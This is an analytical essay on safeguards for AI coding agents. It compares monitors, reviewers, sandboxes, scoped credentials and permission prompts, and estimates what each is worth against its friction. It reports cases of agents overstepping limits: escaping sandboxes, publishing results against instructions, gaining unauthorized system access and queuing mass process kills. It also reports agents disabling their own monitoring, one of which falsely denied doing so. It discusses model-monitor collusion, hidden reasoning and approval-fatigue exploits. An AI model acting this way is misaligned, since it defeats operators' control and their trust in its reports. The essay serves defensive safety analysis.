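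How much the absence of top-level alerts means depends on how many serious cases the monitor would catch. Suppose it reviewed 20 million sessions and catches a share *s* of those that deserve the highest level. If it has found none, the usual 95% upper limit on how often they occur is about

3 ÷ (20,000,000 × *s*).

The limit is one in 6.7 million if the monitor catches every such session, but one in 67,000 if it catches only one in a hundred. In the second case, there could have been 300 serious cases that nobody saw. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The formula also treats sessions as independent, but a model waiting for one valuable opportunity could behave well in all 20 million.

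OpenAI has some evidence that the monitor works. It flagged every incident that employees had reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. But employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which should also be easy for a monitor to catch. In a separate test, where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the latest monitor scored perfectly, though OpenAI says the task is easier than real deployments in several respects.

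### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restrictions. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed the behaviour, but the company noticed it during a limited internal trial and paused access.

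In one case, the model published a result on GitHub although its instructions restricted it to an internal chat channel. The benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results through GitHub, so the model had conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in their own entries.

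Checks on single actions had been insufficient because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence produced a result the user would not have approved. For example, copying a customer database to a test server can be routine, and so can opening a test server to the internet, but an agent that does both on the same server has published the customers' records. Auto-review has the same limitation, and OpenAI warns that it is not protection against scheming.

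A persistent agent also has more chances to benefit from a reviewer's mistakes, and OpenAI found that a model working over a long period can learn an approval system's blind spots. A limit on repeated refusals, like the one in Codex, restricts this learning.

### Judging the whole session

OpenAI's new monitor checks a session while the agent is working for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. If a job runs for days, a monitor that waited for the session to end could discover a problem days late.

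A pause resembles a permission prompt, but it gives the user a specific reason to be suspicious and a record to examine. If pauses are rare, users may take them more seriously. But participants in Yan's experiment often approved overreaching actions that a model had flagged, so some users will probably dismiss correct warnings.

OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and gave users a better view of long sessions. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them.

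To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI considered all the missed ones low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. The test covered known failures, which the designers could study while building the safeguards.

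One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill, which timed out before it could run. If OpenAI rated it low in severity because nothing happened, that is reasonable for a record of past damage. But rating the command by what it would have done would be a better way to judge how much a hostile agent could get past the monitor.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had made the first version of the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less. It doesn't say how often they interrupt users or how many alarms are false.

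### Overeager or subversive

Two other disclosures in 2026 made the question of motive harder to avoid. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two October reports of agents that weakened their monitoring during routine coding jobs. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

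OpenAI explains most of its agents' misbehaviour as an excessive drive to complete the task. In March, it said it had found no evidence of other motives, such as self-preservation or scheming. In October, it was less certain, suggesting that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but saying it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the cause was over-persistence or a tendency to evade monitoring.

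Anthropic has interpreted some of its own incidents similarly. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

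These cases fall between accidental damage and deliberate subversion. An agent that gets around a restriction it has understood is knowingly acting against its operator's wishes. But it usually does so to achieve the user's goal, and OpenAI's long-running model told its user when it was circumventing a check. A sandbox has to withstand such an agent much as it would an attacker, because the agent keeps looking for a way out. Monitoring the agent is easier, because it doesn't hide what it is doing. That makes the false denial in October more worrying, even if the agent was only describing its work carelessly.

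Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing the problems candidly. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but not as a "medium or long term solution" for a model that keeps trying to escape its restrictions. He had hoped to learn that the model now rarely tries to escape, but instead learned that the safeguards catch more of its attempts. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause, and expects more capable models to find gaps nobody has anticipated.

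Mowshowitz also suggests that the right response to frequent misbehaviour might be to abandon the training run and start again, because correcting the model could teach it to hide its misalignment. He concedes that this currently seems an unreasonably high bar. He points out that people learned of the escapes because the models mostly escaped in order to report that they had finished their tasks, and that a model that escaped for another reason might not tell anyone.

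Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, argued against both alarmism and complacency and called for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency. A colleague known as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that OpenAI had taken down a well-loved system even though this slowed its own progress. The pause shows that OpenAI will give up some progress when it finds a problem, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's objection about what happens when a monitor finds nothing.

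OpenAI says the changes made the model safer but does not say how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after them. Those rates would settle much of this dispute. If attempts have become rare, the training is working and the monitor is mainly a backup, but if they are as common as before, OpenAI depends on its monitors improving as fast as its models do.

### A model watching its own kind

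Readers who discussed the March announcement online asked why OpenAI would trust its latest model to monitor itself. If the model began to scheme, the copy acting as the monitor might deliberately not report it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that collusion was a concern that OpenAI needed to measure. The researcher still favoured using the most powerful models as monitors, partly because the main problem OpenAI sees is models' obsession with completing the task. OpenAI also checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

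That is a good answer for overeagerness, because an overeager agent is not colluding with its monitor, and the monitor's task is to find misbehaviour. It is weaker for deliberate subversion, because the older models come from the same company and may have had similar training. One reader pointed out that small models trained on a larger model's outputs could also inherit its misalignment.

Another reader asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against behaviour designed to evade it. The researcher replied that the agent would first have to plan, and that current models seem unable to control what appears in their reasoning, so the planning should be visible to the monitor. Testing the monitor against models trained to disguise their reasoning was also a high priority for OpenAI. The defence therefore depends on a limitation of current models that later ones may not have.

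Some readers worried that publishing the coverage rate could help a scheming model. The researcher thought making monitoring an industry norm mattered more, since other companies seemed to be doing less of it. A capable model might assume somebody was monitoring it anyway, so keeping the rate secret would probably help little.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is relevant to how likely serious subversion is. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models is low. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

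Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without the company knowing. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore relies more on such a model not existing than on the safeguards stopping one.

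Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

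The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. The review is useful because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough, that conclusion will become less reassuring as they improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

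Neither OpenAI's five months of monitoring nor METR's review produced a confirmed case of a coding agent pursuing a hidden aim of its own. OpenAI's monitor would probably have caught a clumsy attempt, especially one the agent planned in its notes. The monitoring offers much weaker evidence about a model that could keep its plans out of its notes.

### What monitoring costs and what a team could copy

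OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute the monitor uses. A powerful model reads nearly every session, and other monitors read it again. Reading a finished record probably takes much less compute than producing it, since a coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in one job. A live monitor uses more compute because it has to keep checking the record as it grows.

A simple first filter can reduce the number of transcripts that a model has to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like its earlier security incidents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.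 This approach works when investigators know what traces to look for, but it could miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

The staff time needed to review alerts seems manageable at OpenAI's scale. A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, and a few people could examine seven sessions much more carefully than a developer reads hundreds of permission prompts. OpenAI divides the escalated cases between a safety oversight team and a security incident team. It doesn't report how many lower-level alerts there were or how long the investigations took.

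Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy. The monitor reads everything they write to their agents, along with any passwords or customer data in the output. OpenAI limits the intrusion by showing people only the sessions that appear problematic. It still has to protect the stored records, which would be valuable to a thief.

An ordinary team could copy much of the system on a smaller scale:

| OpenAI's measure | A small team's version | Main cost |
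| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete session records | Logs in storage that the agent cannot change | Storage, and protection for any secrets in the logs |
| Automated review after each session | A second model that answers a few fixed questions about the log | Extra model calls and some false alarms |
| Severity levels and investigators | One named person who receives only the serious alerts | A few hours a week, and cover for holidays |
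| A monitor that can pause a session | A limit on repeated refusals, after which the agent must wait for a person | Stalled overnight jobs |
| Tests based on past failures | A replay of each incident after a change of model or settings | Time to rebuild the situation safely |

The fixed questions could include whether the agent used a credential the task didn't need, switched off a check, or kept trying after a refusal. If a team runs 200 sessions a week and the reviewing model raises a false alarm in 1% of them, somebody has to look at two harmless sessions a week. The team should also keep the monitor's settings where no agent can edit them.

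A small team usually can't read a commercial model's full reasoning or retrain the model after an incident. But it can easily choose a monitor from a different company than the one that made its agent, which would reduce the risk that the monitor and agent share flaws or collude. The drawback is that a second company would receive the team's code and logs.

A review after the session could not have saved PocketOS's database. A review would have been more useful if, in an earlier session, the agent had searched for credentials it didn't need but done no harm. An alert about that session would have given the company a reason to find the Railway token and delete it.

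## Which safeguards are worth their friction under each threat model

A safeguard that works well against a careless agent may do little against a hostile one, and the most annoying safeguards aren't always the strongest. The table compares eight safeguards, using the cases described so far. It assumes the developer has turned each one on and configured it sensibly.

| Safeguard | Accidental damage | Hijack | Deliberate subversion |
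| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts | Stop a mistake if the command looks dangerous, but `prisma migrate diff` looked harmless | Stop little. The RoguePilot theft needed no approval, according to SecurityWeek | Stop little, because the model can wait for a request that a busy user will approve |
| Action reviewer | Blocks many open mistakes, such as the PocketOS agent's hunt for a token, but fewer when the request is vague | Blocks many actions nobody asked for, but doesn't examine ordinary edits such as the forged signing key | Blocks blatant attempts, but a patient model can act when an ordinary task gives it a reason |
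| Process sandbox | Stops damage outside the workspace, whatever the command looks like | Stops data from reaching unapproved sites, but not planted changes to project code | Blocks forbidden writes and connections unless the model finds a flaw or wins an exception |
| Virtual machine | Stops much the same accidents as a process sandbox, with more setup | Also contains hostile code that attacks the kernel, but leaves the project folder exposed | Puts up the strongest barrier to escape, but doesn't check the code that leaves it |
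| Scoped credentials | Prevent the PocketOS deletion if the token can only manage domains | Leave little to steal. A read-only token would have been almost useless to a RoguePilot thief | Cap the damage, but the model can misuse whatever permissions remain |
| Undo | Reverses deletions, as Railway's 48-hour delay now does | Reverses changes to files, but can't recall leaked data | Helps only if somebody notices in time, and a subtle flaw can outlast the delay |
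| Code review | Catches many bugs, but not commands the agent has already run | Could catch the forged key by checking it against a record the agent can't edit | Weak so far. Sabotage reached the committed code in 83 of 88 unmonitored sessions in one study |
| Session monitoring | Too slow for a nine-second deletion, but can reveal an earlier near miss | Can reveal a theft in time to cancel the stolen key | Looks for intent directly, as long as the model's reasoning reveals it |

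Approval prompts, reviewers, code review and monitoring all depend on a person or model recognizing harm, so they lose most of their value when an adversary disguises it. Sandboxes and narrow credentials lose less because they limit what the agent can reach. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, makes a similar distinction in its advice on agent safety. A permission check can block a command or let it run, but it can't control what the command does once it is running. Because a coding agent has to run code it has just written, a check that allows this lets the agent run almost anything.

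Limits on access have gaps too. OpenAI's long-running model got past its sandbox in about an hour. Agents can also do more than they were asked while respecting every permission, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described. For example, an agent with a token limited to staging could still wipe a staging database that a colleague was using.

### A break-even test

A safeguard pays for itself if

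*L* × *s* > *F*,

where *L* is the loss a team expects in a year without the safeguard, *s* is the share of that loss the safeguard prevents, and *F* is a year's friction in money. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster times its cost, so a 5% yearly chance of losing $500,000 counts as $25,000. Dividing *F* by *s* gives the smallest expected loss at which the safeguard is worth having.

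In a hypothetical team, 20 developers each answer 50 permission prompts a day and spend 10 seconds on each, for a total of about 2.8 hours a day. At $100 an hour over 250 working days, the prompts cost about $69,000 a year. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the prompts prevent the same share of harm, they break even when the team's expected loss without them is about $510,000 a year. That is more than $25,000 per developer, and a team that expected to lose that much would probably stop using the agent.

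The 13.6% is a share of commands and isn't weighted by the losses they would cause, so the calculation assumes that people catch expensive disasters no more often than cheap ones. They may in fact catch the expensive ones more often. But the 10-second estimate is probably too low. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If one prompt in 50 breaks a developer's concentration for 10 minutes, the friction rises to about $153,000 a year and the break-even loss to about $1.1 million.

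*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an intervention is worth its friction only if it changes people's decisions at the point where they rely on the agent too much. A prompt that the user approves without reading takes time but prevents nothing.

An action reviewer that stops 89% of the harm should cause far less friction than the prompts. Suppose it examines the same 1,000 actions a day, wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, as in Anthropic's March test, and each wrongful block takes two minutes of somebody's time. The friction then costs about $3,300 a year, so the reviewer breaks even if the expected harm without it is about $3,700 a year. If it caused as much friction as the prompts, it would break even at about $78,000. Individual and team subscribers can leave out the cost of the reviewer's computing because Anthropic has stopped charging them for it.

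The cost is low only if the false positive rate is low. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 12% of the legitimate actions in a set of banking and messaging tasks. At that rate, if each block took someone two minutes, the blocks would cost $100,000 a year, more than the prompts do. The real cost would be lower, because a blocked agent often finds another way without involving anyone.

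A team could also keep every prompt and add the reviewer, but the prompts could then prevent only the harm that the reviewer lets through. Anthropic's testers refused six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewer had allowed. If the prompts prevent that extra 0.6% of the harm and still cost $69,000, the expected loss would have to exceed $12 million a year to justify them.

### Vague requests

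The 89% figure comes from clearly dangerous commands. Yang and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the 128 ambiguous infrastructure tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

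Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the user's authority, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The researchers had set Codex to review commands that normally run in its sandbox without review, so its figure doesn't reflect its default settings. All three reviewers also blocked some authorized actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that they could tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

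A stronger model didn't solve the problem. Given Claude Code's recorded requests, Claude Opus 5.5 let through just one of the 24 bad actions, but only because it refused to answer the more careful second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

Most of the misses happened because the reviewers didn't have the relevant rule. Of the 143 bad actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor any tool output had stated. A human reviewer without that rule would have had the same difficulty. When the researchers added one sentence saying which owner, environment and component the agent could touch, the reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer authorized actions.

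The sentence stating the limits also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs that included it, no agent proposed an action outside those limits. Eight such sentences covered all 128 tasks, so a team could write a few and reuse them, which makes this one of the lowest-friction safeguards against accidents. An agent that meant harm could ignore the sentence, but the reviewer would still have a rule to compare its actions with.

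### When an adversary chooses the harm

A test can estimate *s* for accidents, but against an adversary who adapts, *s* should be the share for harm chosen to avoid that safeguard.

Let *d*(*a*) be the damage from an action *a*, and *m*(*a*) the chance that the safeguard misses it. Without the safeguard, an adversary who wants the most damage picks the action with the largest *d*(*a*). With the safeguard in place, it picks the largest *m*(*a*) × *d*(*a*). The share prevented is

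*s* = 1 − max[*m*(*a*) × *d*(*a*)] ÷ max *d*(*a*).

Suppose a reviewer always stops nine of ten equally damaging attacks and always misses the tenth. A test that tries each attack once gives a score of 90%, but an adversary who knows the gap uses the tenth attack, and *s* is zero. If the team then narrows a credential so that the tenth attack can do only a tenth of the damage, *s* rises to 90%, even though the reviewer still misses that attack. Sandboxes, scoped credentials and undo all make missed attacks less harmful.

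The formula assumes an adversary with perfect knowledge. Real adversaries know less, so the true share probably lies between the formula's answer and the test score. The next table shows how much this gap matters, using the two amounts of friction calculated above.

| Share of harm the reviewer stops | Where the share comes from | Break-even loss if friction is $69,000 | Break-even loss if friction is $3,300 |
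| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89% | Clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study | $78,000 | $3,700 |
| 46% | Claude Code's reviewer on vague requests | $151,000 | $7,200 |
| 10% | An invented rate for an adapting adversary | $694,000 | $33,000 |

A reviewer that adds little friction can therefore be worth keeping even if an adversary defeats it most of the time. But it would be a mistake to drop a stronger limit on the assumption that the reviewer stops 89% of hijacks.

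An adversary can exploit a user's fatigue with approval prompts. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who could send unlimited approval requests always got a harmful one through, and limiting the number of requests cut the success rate to between 45% and 60%. The paper also varied how quickly simulated users tired and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are "the ones that matter".

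### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

Most developers have to decide how much to spend on the third column of the first table. In the Understanding AI article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that they can get most of the control they need from least privilege, the old security principle of giving each worker or program only the access its job requires.

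Strict limits are awkward for employees, who do many different tasks in a week. With agents, a company can run a fresh copy for each task, in a sandbox that holds only the files the task needs and usually no real customer data. Nobody then has to approve individual steps. If the result is bad, the user deletes that copy and starts another. Before the code reaches customers, it goes through the checks companies built for human programmers, such as tests, review and a gradual release that might begin with 1% of users.

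Lee was answering a 2024 paper in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition could force organizations to give up costly human checks. He replies that banks and hospitals could already move faster with less oversight but choose not to, because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay does. Organizations also have long experience limiting the damage self-interested people can do, and he expects similar methods to work on scheming agents.

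Lee's own experience shows how easily a developer can stray from least privilege. He often didn't understand what Claude Code was asking to do, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He felt safe partly because he believed it could reach only the project folder. But Scott Logic found that commands in Claude Code's sandbox could by default read the whole computer and the user's environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords, so anyone who wants least privilege has to check the settings.

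One of Lee's readers objected that a sandbox works only if the AI can't break out of it, and that human approval works only if the AI can't persuade the people approving its actions. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, which removes the extreme version of this worry, but OpenAI's long-running model showed that the ordinary version remains.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, questions whether an agent with such narrow access can be useful. He contrasts how a cloud provider handles its customers with how it handles its own engineers. It treats customers as outsiders and builds fixed, automated barriers so that no code a customer runs can reach another customer's data. It can't confine its engineers in the same way, because they need wide and detailed access to do their jobs. Instead, it relies on human checks, requiring a second engineer to approve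 sensitive commands and review code. The threat of dismissal also means that a dishonest engineer gets few chances to probe the defences.

Shlegeris thinks that security staff at AI companies often picture their internal agents as outsiders confined to a small, locked-down system. He guesses that agents doing research and engineering will need an insider's access. They would then combine the difficulties of securing against insiders and outsiders, because they would have broad access, like employees, and be numerous, like outside users.

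People who replied to him disagreed about the guess. One thought that a human becomes the bottleneck wherever an agent lacks an employee's access, so companies will keep widening that access. Another pointed out that human programmers would also ship faster with full control of the production database, but most companies still don't give it to them. A third expected a company to get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access, with the agent asking when it needed more.

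The evidence so far suggests that whether narrow access is practical depends on the job. GitHub's cloud agent can access only a single repository while it works, so narrow access suits much routine programming. Scott Logic is less optimistic about broader work, because agents are most useful when they can also write to services such as source control and issue trackers, and a team could soon end up granting them most of a developer's privileges.

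OpenAI wants agents like Codex to eventually be trustworthy enough to have an employee's permissions, though Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were not there yet. They placed this goal in the "far future", which they said in a footnote might mean late 2026. Even if Lee is right that narrow access is enough for most jobs, Shlegeris may still be right about what AI companies will do.

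The comparison with staff also fails in two ways. One person replying to Shlegeris observed that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a plan to cheat their client. It would be much easier if they shared a brain, as separate agents running on one model nearly do. And a company can dismiss one bad programmer out of a hundred, whereas a flaw in one agent requires changing every copy.

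### A solo developer

A developer working alone on a project with no customers yet might lose a week's work, worth $4,000, to an agent once every two years, for an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Fifty prompts a day would cost this developer about $3,500 a year and prevent about $270 of harm. Spending 30 seconds a day sending changes to a remote server would cost about $210 a year and, if it saved 80% of the lost work, prevent $1,600 of harm. These figures are invented too, but they would have to be badly wrong for the prompts to be the better safeguard.

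A process sandbox is also worth having where it works without setup, as on a Mac. A virtual machine is harder to justify unless the developer runs a lot of unfamiliar code. In Prasakis's survey, nine of the 35 agent users who had never isolated their agents said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort, which may be a fair judgement about a virtual machine. Another 21 had never considered isolation.

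Lee's argument holds up well for this developer. Each job is small, the agent rarely needs access to anything else, and the developer can throw away bad work. Shlegeris's worry about insiders hardly applies. This changes if the developer publishes a package that thousands of companies install. A hijacked agent could then harm all of them, and the developer's own expected loss would no longer be a good guide to how much protection to use.

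### A company with production access

For a company like PocketOS, one bad action can stop the business. If the same team of 20 developers faces a 5% yearly chance of a $500,000 disaster, its expected loss is $25,000 a year. Prompts on every action still aren't worth their cost, because they break even only at an expected loss of about $510,000 a year.

A few well-chosen prompts could be worth their friction. If each developer sees only two a day, for production changes, and spends 30 seconds on each, the friction is about $8,300 a year. If people who see so few prompts catch half of the harm, the prompts break even when the harm would otherwise be about $16,700 a year. Scoped credentials look better. At two hours of an engineer's time a month, they would cost $2,400 a year, and a 60% reduction in harm would be worth $15,000.

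Abdelwahab describes a way to get such a decision without interrupting each step. Railway's dashboard can collect an agent's changes to a project's infrastructure into one list, and none of them take effect until somebody deploys them. The user judges a finished proposal, as Lee recommends. But the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard by calling the API directly, so a company needs to restrict the credentials as well.

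Lee's case therefore mostly succeeds here, provided the company really has the tests, reviews and narrowly scoped keys he assumes. Shlegeris's question matters for the few jobs that need broad access, such as repairing a live system during an outage. For those jobs, a company could have a second person sign off on the riskiest commands and give the agent the key only while the job lasts. The main threats are still accidents and hijacks, and limiting access to guard against them also gives some protection against subversion without extra measures.

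### An AI laboratory

An AI company has much more to lose from a single action. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer stopped it. Nothing in the description suggests hostility, but preventing even one accident of this size could justify years of reviewing.

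Guarding against subversion deserves a bigger share of the budget here than anywhere else, because the agents help build their successors. Lee's method still covers part of the work. For instance, OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every pull request inside the company. But his safeguards assume agents do separate tasks whose results people can inspect. A research agent that runs experiments for days on shared hardware, with access to valuable code, looks much more like the insiders Shlegeris describes.

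The break-even test is least reliable for such a company because nobody can say whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a subversive model is one in a hundred or one in a million. If the damage would be $10 billion, the expected yearly loss is $100 million in the first case and $10,000 in the second. A monitoring team that costs $2 million a year and prevents 10% of the harm would save an expected $10 million a year in the first case but only $1,000 in the second. A lab can still measure *s* under pressure, by having capable testers or models try to defeat the safeguard, and can start by buying the measures that also prevent accidents.

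A lab also doesn't bear the whole loss when a safeguard fails. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so counting only OpenAI's losses would have undervalued containing the models.
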